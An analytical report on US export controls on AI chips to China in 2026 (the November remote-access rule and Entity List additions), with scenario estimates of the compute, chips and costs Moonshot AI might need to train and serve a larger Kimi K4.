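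China's total supply of AI chips in 2026 is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' figure covers restricted Nvidia chips and IFP's covers H20s, but neither includes Chinese chips like those Meituan reportedly used. Estimates of diverted chips have to rely on indirect evidence, such as shipments, power contracts and sightings of servers, so they could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction.

Of the three views, the claim that the controls bind fits Moonshot's conduct best. The company searched several countries for chips and apparently faced high prices, while its American competitors could simply order them. The controls made computing scarcer and more expensive for Moonshot, but they did not stop it from training K3.

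Export controls may also hurt the US. EconoTimes suggests that tighter limits on access could push Chinese developers towards domestic chips and more efficient methods, reducing Nvidia's sales. Huang makes the same argument, and LongCat 2.0 is the main reason to take it seriously. But Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips even when Washington allowed them, so looser controls might not have preserved Nvidia's market in China for long.

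### The American response since July 2026

The Trump administration was wary of acting against Chinese AI companies before K3 appeared. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence for American goods. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

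*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* reports that officials had also spent months examining whether firms were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Li (2026) wrote in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* that, after Kratsios's accusations in July, the government was investigating Moonshot over both the chips and the use of Fable's outputs. The government has not published any findings.

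By late August a small group in the administration was drafting a rule on remote access, as The Information first reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. The timing suggests that K3 may have made the work more urgent, but a scandal at Nvidia was the more immediate cause of the rule's release. Huang resigned as chief executive in the second week of November, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

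BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (The "super intelligence" in the title is ordinary AI. An executive order has changed the government's term for it.)

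Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 5,100 H20s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into connected parts.

The threshold looks well chosen for preventing the training of a model like K3. At 35% utilisation, 760 H200s would need more than two years to complete its main run, based on the middle estimate of the compute required. But they could repeat K2's main run in about four and a half months, and several unconnected sites of that size could easily serve users. This may be why SemiAnalysis, according to AIAIAI.FYI, expects Chinese developers to train their models at home and run them abroad.

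Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to end the service or get a licence, which BIS will decide case by case. Operators who do neither "face future export restrictions". Most will want newer chips eventually, though the threat may not worry a company that already has all the chips it wants. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, enough to rent roughly half a million to a million Hopper-class chips for a year at the $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour used earlier.

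The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sales. A week earlier, Nvidia had started requiring its cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese business, according to Downing.

On 23 November the Commerce Department filed another rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List. BIS will refuse licences for them by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) dates the investigation of Megaspeed to 2024, long before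 K3.

One of the seven companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). The listing brings the US measures close to Moonshot's supplier, but no public evidence links Apex to the 20,000 chips.

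Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the export-control statute to cover remote access. By mid-November it had passed the House but had not become law. The new rule already does much of what the bill would do, but an administration can withdraw a rule, as this one did with its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would be harder to undo and would remove much of the present legal doubt about BIS's authority over cloud computing.

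By early December, no published US measure had named Moonshot. Adding the company to the Entity List would have little effect on its supply of advanced chips, because sellers already need a licence for them, but it could deter foreign cloud companies and investors. It would not affect access to K3, whose weights anyone can download. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary from July, similarly argues that if the US banned Chinese models, developers everywhere else would go on using them.

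## What the search for more chips suggests about Kimi K4

The November rule came while Moonshot was looking for chips for its next model, Kimi K4. In late July, two people who knew of the plans told The Information that K4 would be "significantly larger in size than K3". Two people also said that Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips to prepare for K4 and later models. Bloomberg's sources described a search for chips to train the next model, according to Rooprai. No parameter count, token count or release date for K4 seems to have become public since then, so its training compute can only be estimated using scenarios.

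### The news since July

Moonshot's latest model, K3.1 Pro, is K3 with further training rather than a larger model. *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (Cheng, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, 11 points more than its predecessor. K3 scored 57 in July, but on an older version of the index. The gain is large for a model made without a new main training run, which suggests that Moonshot used a good deal of its computing after July on further training.

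Besides the Indonesian deal it later dropped, Moonshot was discussing clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs with at least one European data centre in early November, according to a CNBC report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

If the European chips were GB300s, 8,000 of them would have about as much computing power as 20,000 of the faster Hopper chips. So Moonshot was apparently considering at least doubling the computing power that Bloomberg's sources say it has from Alibaba.

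### How much computing K4 might need

If K4 activates twice as many parameters as K3, about 208 billion, and Moonshot trains it on 50 trillion tokens, the main run would need about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This assumes six FLOP per activated parameter per token, and is more than three times the middle estimate for K3. The run would take about 105 days on 20,000 of the faster Hopper chips at 35% utilisation.

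The table varies both assumptions. The last column gives the number of GB300s that could finish the run in 90 days, also at 35% utilisation.

| Activated parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Days on 20,000 H100s, H800s or H200s | GB300s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, as in K3 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10^25 | 52 | 4,600 |
| 208 billion | 30 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 63 | 5,500 |
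| 208 billion | 50 trillion | 6.3 × 10^25 | 105 | 9,200 |
| 208 billion | 100 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 209 | 18,400 |
| 313 billion | 50 trillion | 9.4 × 10^25 | 157 | 13,800 |
| 313 billion | 100 trillion | 1.9 × 10^26 | 314 | 27,600 |

A model with 208 billion activated parameters would be trained on about 100 trillion tokens at K2's ratio of tokens to parameters. If GB300s reached only 25% utilisation, the main scenario would require 12,900 of them instead of 9,200.

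The first row matters because "larger in size" probably refers to total parameters, the number most people know K3 by. Moonshot could double that total to 5.6 trillion by adding experts and still activate 104 billion parameters per token, so K4 would need no more arithmetic per token than K3. The training state would take up about 67 terabytes, the memory of about 830 H100s, which is still a small part of the cluster.

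Better methods would let Moonshot reach the same result with a smaller model or fewer tokens, and so with fewer FLOP. If it improved on K3's methods by a factor of 1.5, it could match the main scenario in 70 days on the Hopper cluster, or in 90 days on 6,100 GB300s. If it instead improved on them by a factor of 2.5, the gain it claims for K3 over K2, it could do so in 42 days on the Hopper cluster, or in 90 days on 3,700 GB300s.

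Moonshot didn't use its last efficiency gain to save chips, though. Another sixfold increase in training compute, like the one from K2 to K3 in the middle case, would bring K4 to about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the Hopper cluster nearly 200 days.

### Whether the main run has outgrown the cluster

In the main scenario, training K4 on 20,000 of the faster Hopper chips would take 105 days, which is long but manageable, or only about two months with 30 trillion tokens. The scenario therefore doesn't support the simplest explanation of the search, that the cluster can't train K4 in a reasonable time, although the people who spoke to The Information and Bloomberg did connect the chips with the next model. The cluster is clearly too small for the main run only if K4 is much larger than the scenario assumes, if Moonshot trains it on something like 100 trillion tokens, or if other work takes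 up half of the chips.

If Alibaba's chips are H20s, the training run in the main scenario would instead take almost two years, and Moonshot would have to find other chips for almost any K4 worth building.

The other possibility is that research, reinforcement learning and customers have outgrown the cluster. If K4's main run took up 22.6% of Moonshot's research computing, the share that Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, the research as a whole would occupy 20,000 of the faster chips for about 15 months. At Z.ai's share it would take 28 months, and at OpenAI's, 36. To fit all of it into a year, Moonshot would have to add somewhere between 2,100 and 15,700 GB300s, before counting any chips for users. (These figures may be too high, because small experiments don't necessarily become more expensive when the final model gets bigger.)

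The best-documented need for more chips is serving customers. Customer demand caused the subscription pause in July and was reportedly the main reason for the European talks. A larger K4 would take more chips to serve, even if its main training run went smoothly. If it had twice K3's total parameters and the same compression, it would take up about 3.1 terabytes. That is too large for a server with eight B300s, which can hold K3. Holding one copy would take three H200 servers or five H20 servers, though a GB300 rack could still hold it easily.

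So if the Hopper chips are the faster kind, the search probably has more to do with the work around the main training run than with the run itself. The two needs are hard to separate, though. If Moonshot moved its customers to new chips in Europe, it could train K4 on the whole Hopper cluster for 105 days, so the new chips would make K4 possible even if they weren't used to train it. A cluster of 8,000 GB300s could also do the main run in about 103 days, so the size of the request fits both purposes.

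### Whether Moonshot can afford it

Moonshot aimed to raise $1 billion to $2 billion but raised $3.5 billion in July, at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further private round in the autumn and plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027.

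The main scenario takes about 50 million GPU-hours on the faster Hopper chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu use, this would cost $75 million to $150 million, or 2% to 4% of the July round. At the research shares above, all of K4's research would cost between $330 million and $1.6 billion. The upper end is nearly half of the round, but a company that investors value at $50 billion can probably raise more.

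Money becomes a tighter limit when chips are scarce. The disputed documents on servers in Qingyang put the price of a server with eight B300s at about $2 million, compared with roughly $450,000 at the American rate. Renting 8,000 chips on the same terms would cost about $2 billion instead of $450 million. Moonshot could pay the American price several times over, but the Chinese price would use up more than half of what it raised in July.

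American cloud companies could relieve both shortages. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* relays a Reuters report of Moonshot's early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3. Moonshot would get up to 30% of the revenue, and the cloud companies would supply the chips. But the US Treasury Secretary has suggested blacklisting Moonshot, which could prevent a deal.

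### Moonshot's options for its next chips

More Hopper chips would require the fewest changes to Moonshot's software. Another 20,000 of the faster chips would cut the main scenario to 52 days, if one fast network could connect all 40,000. Breakdowns would be a bigger problem, because such a cluster would stop about every 70 minutes at the rate Meta saw with Llama. Saving a copy of a 5.6-trillion-parameter model, about 56 terabytes, would take around three hours at the speed Feng and Bertoncini started with, so Moonshot would need storage several times faster.

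Importing H200s under licence would be the best version of this option and would have almost no technical drawbacks, but Moonshot would depend on approval from both the US and Chinese governments.

H20s would be useful for serving customers and for generating attempts during reinforcement learning, but not for the main training run. Moonshot has already adapted some of its software to them. Its attention software processes prompts on an H20 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as a baseline, according to 吕 (2026), *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (roughly, "Kimi K3's deployment goes beyond Nvidia's ecosystem, and it completes a prototype 45-nanometre inference chip").

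Blackwell chips rented abroad would be the best technical option for a larger K4, because each GB300 rack could hold a complete copy of the finished model. Moonshot's engineers would still have to tune the traffic between experts for racks of 72 chips instead of servers of eight.

The November rule has made this route much harder. The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, as Morrison Foerster explain, so moving from Indonesia to Europe doesn't avoid it. The threshold equals only about 200 to 300 GB300s, depending on which number format is used to rate the chip. Even 300 would take more than seven years to complete the main scenario. Tang adds that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users, which makes it harder to rent through an intermediary.

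Moonshot could also look for Blackwells that are already in China, though the Qingyang documents, if genuine, show how awkward that can be. The 32 servers belong to a company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, and it bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, according to Stan. Moonshot would need about 36 deals of that size to get the 9,200 chips for a 90-day run.

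Small lots of chips in different cities are also poorly suited to a main training run. If two sites each trained a copy of a 5.6-trillion-parameter K4, they would have to exchange about 11 terabytes after every batch. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, this would take about 15 minutes, twice as long as for K3.

Huawei's chips are the main alternative to Nvidia's. K3 launched with support for them, which helps companies run the finished model, but training also requires software for the backward pass and for synchronizing thousands of chips. MoonEP, which distributes the experts' work among chips, relies on Nvidia's fast links, so Moonshot would have to rewrite it for Huawei's network.

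According to commonly published specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. Moonshot would need about 25,000 of them to match 20,000 H100s at the same utilisation, or 36,000 if it got only 25% utilisation from the less familiar hardware. Huawei also connects 384 of these chips in a single system with fast links, which would suit a model with as many experts as K3.

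Ferreira reports that a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said training frontier models on Chinese chips is difficult or impossible. By the same account, those chips are a generation or two behind Nvidia's, and buyers wait several months for them. "Impossible" looks too strong if Meituan did train LongCat 2.0 on Chinese chips, but a long wait would be a serious obstacle to a 2027 release.

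K3 itself may make it easier to switch chips. 吕 reports that in Moonshot's test of low-level programming, the model cut the running time of its own KDA attention program by 73.6% within 24 hours. A company with such a model could adapt individual programs to new chips much faster than before, but it would still have to get the network and thousands of unfamiliar chips to work reliably for months.

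### Reasons to doubt that more chips mean a much larger model

Even if all the reports of a search are true, K4 may not need much more arithmetic than K3. Moonshot may want some of the new chips to replace any capacity that it rents abroad and could lose when the November rule's grace period ends in February. The European talks and the Indonesian deal could also have been alternative ways to meet the same need, in which case adding them together would overstate Moonshot's plans.

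The description of K4 dates from July, when Moonshot could still rent Blackwells abroad with few restrictions. Moonshot was also raising money, which gave people close to it some reason to describe its next model as ambitious. Earlier in the year, its president, Yutong Zhang, had said that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune, and that this had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. After losing the Indonesian deal, Moonshot may have to concentrate on them again and make K4 smaller than it planned.

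The terms of Moonshot's next deal would be better evidence of K4's size than the number of chips. A lease of a few months on one tightly connected cluster would suggest a large main training run. Leases of several years on scattered sites would be better suited to serving customers and reinforcement learning, so they would be weak evidence of K4's size.
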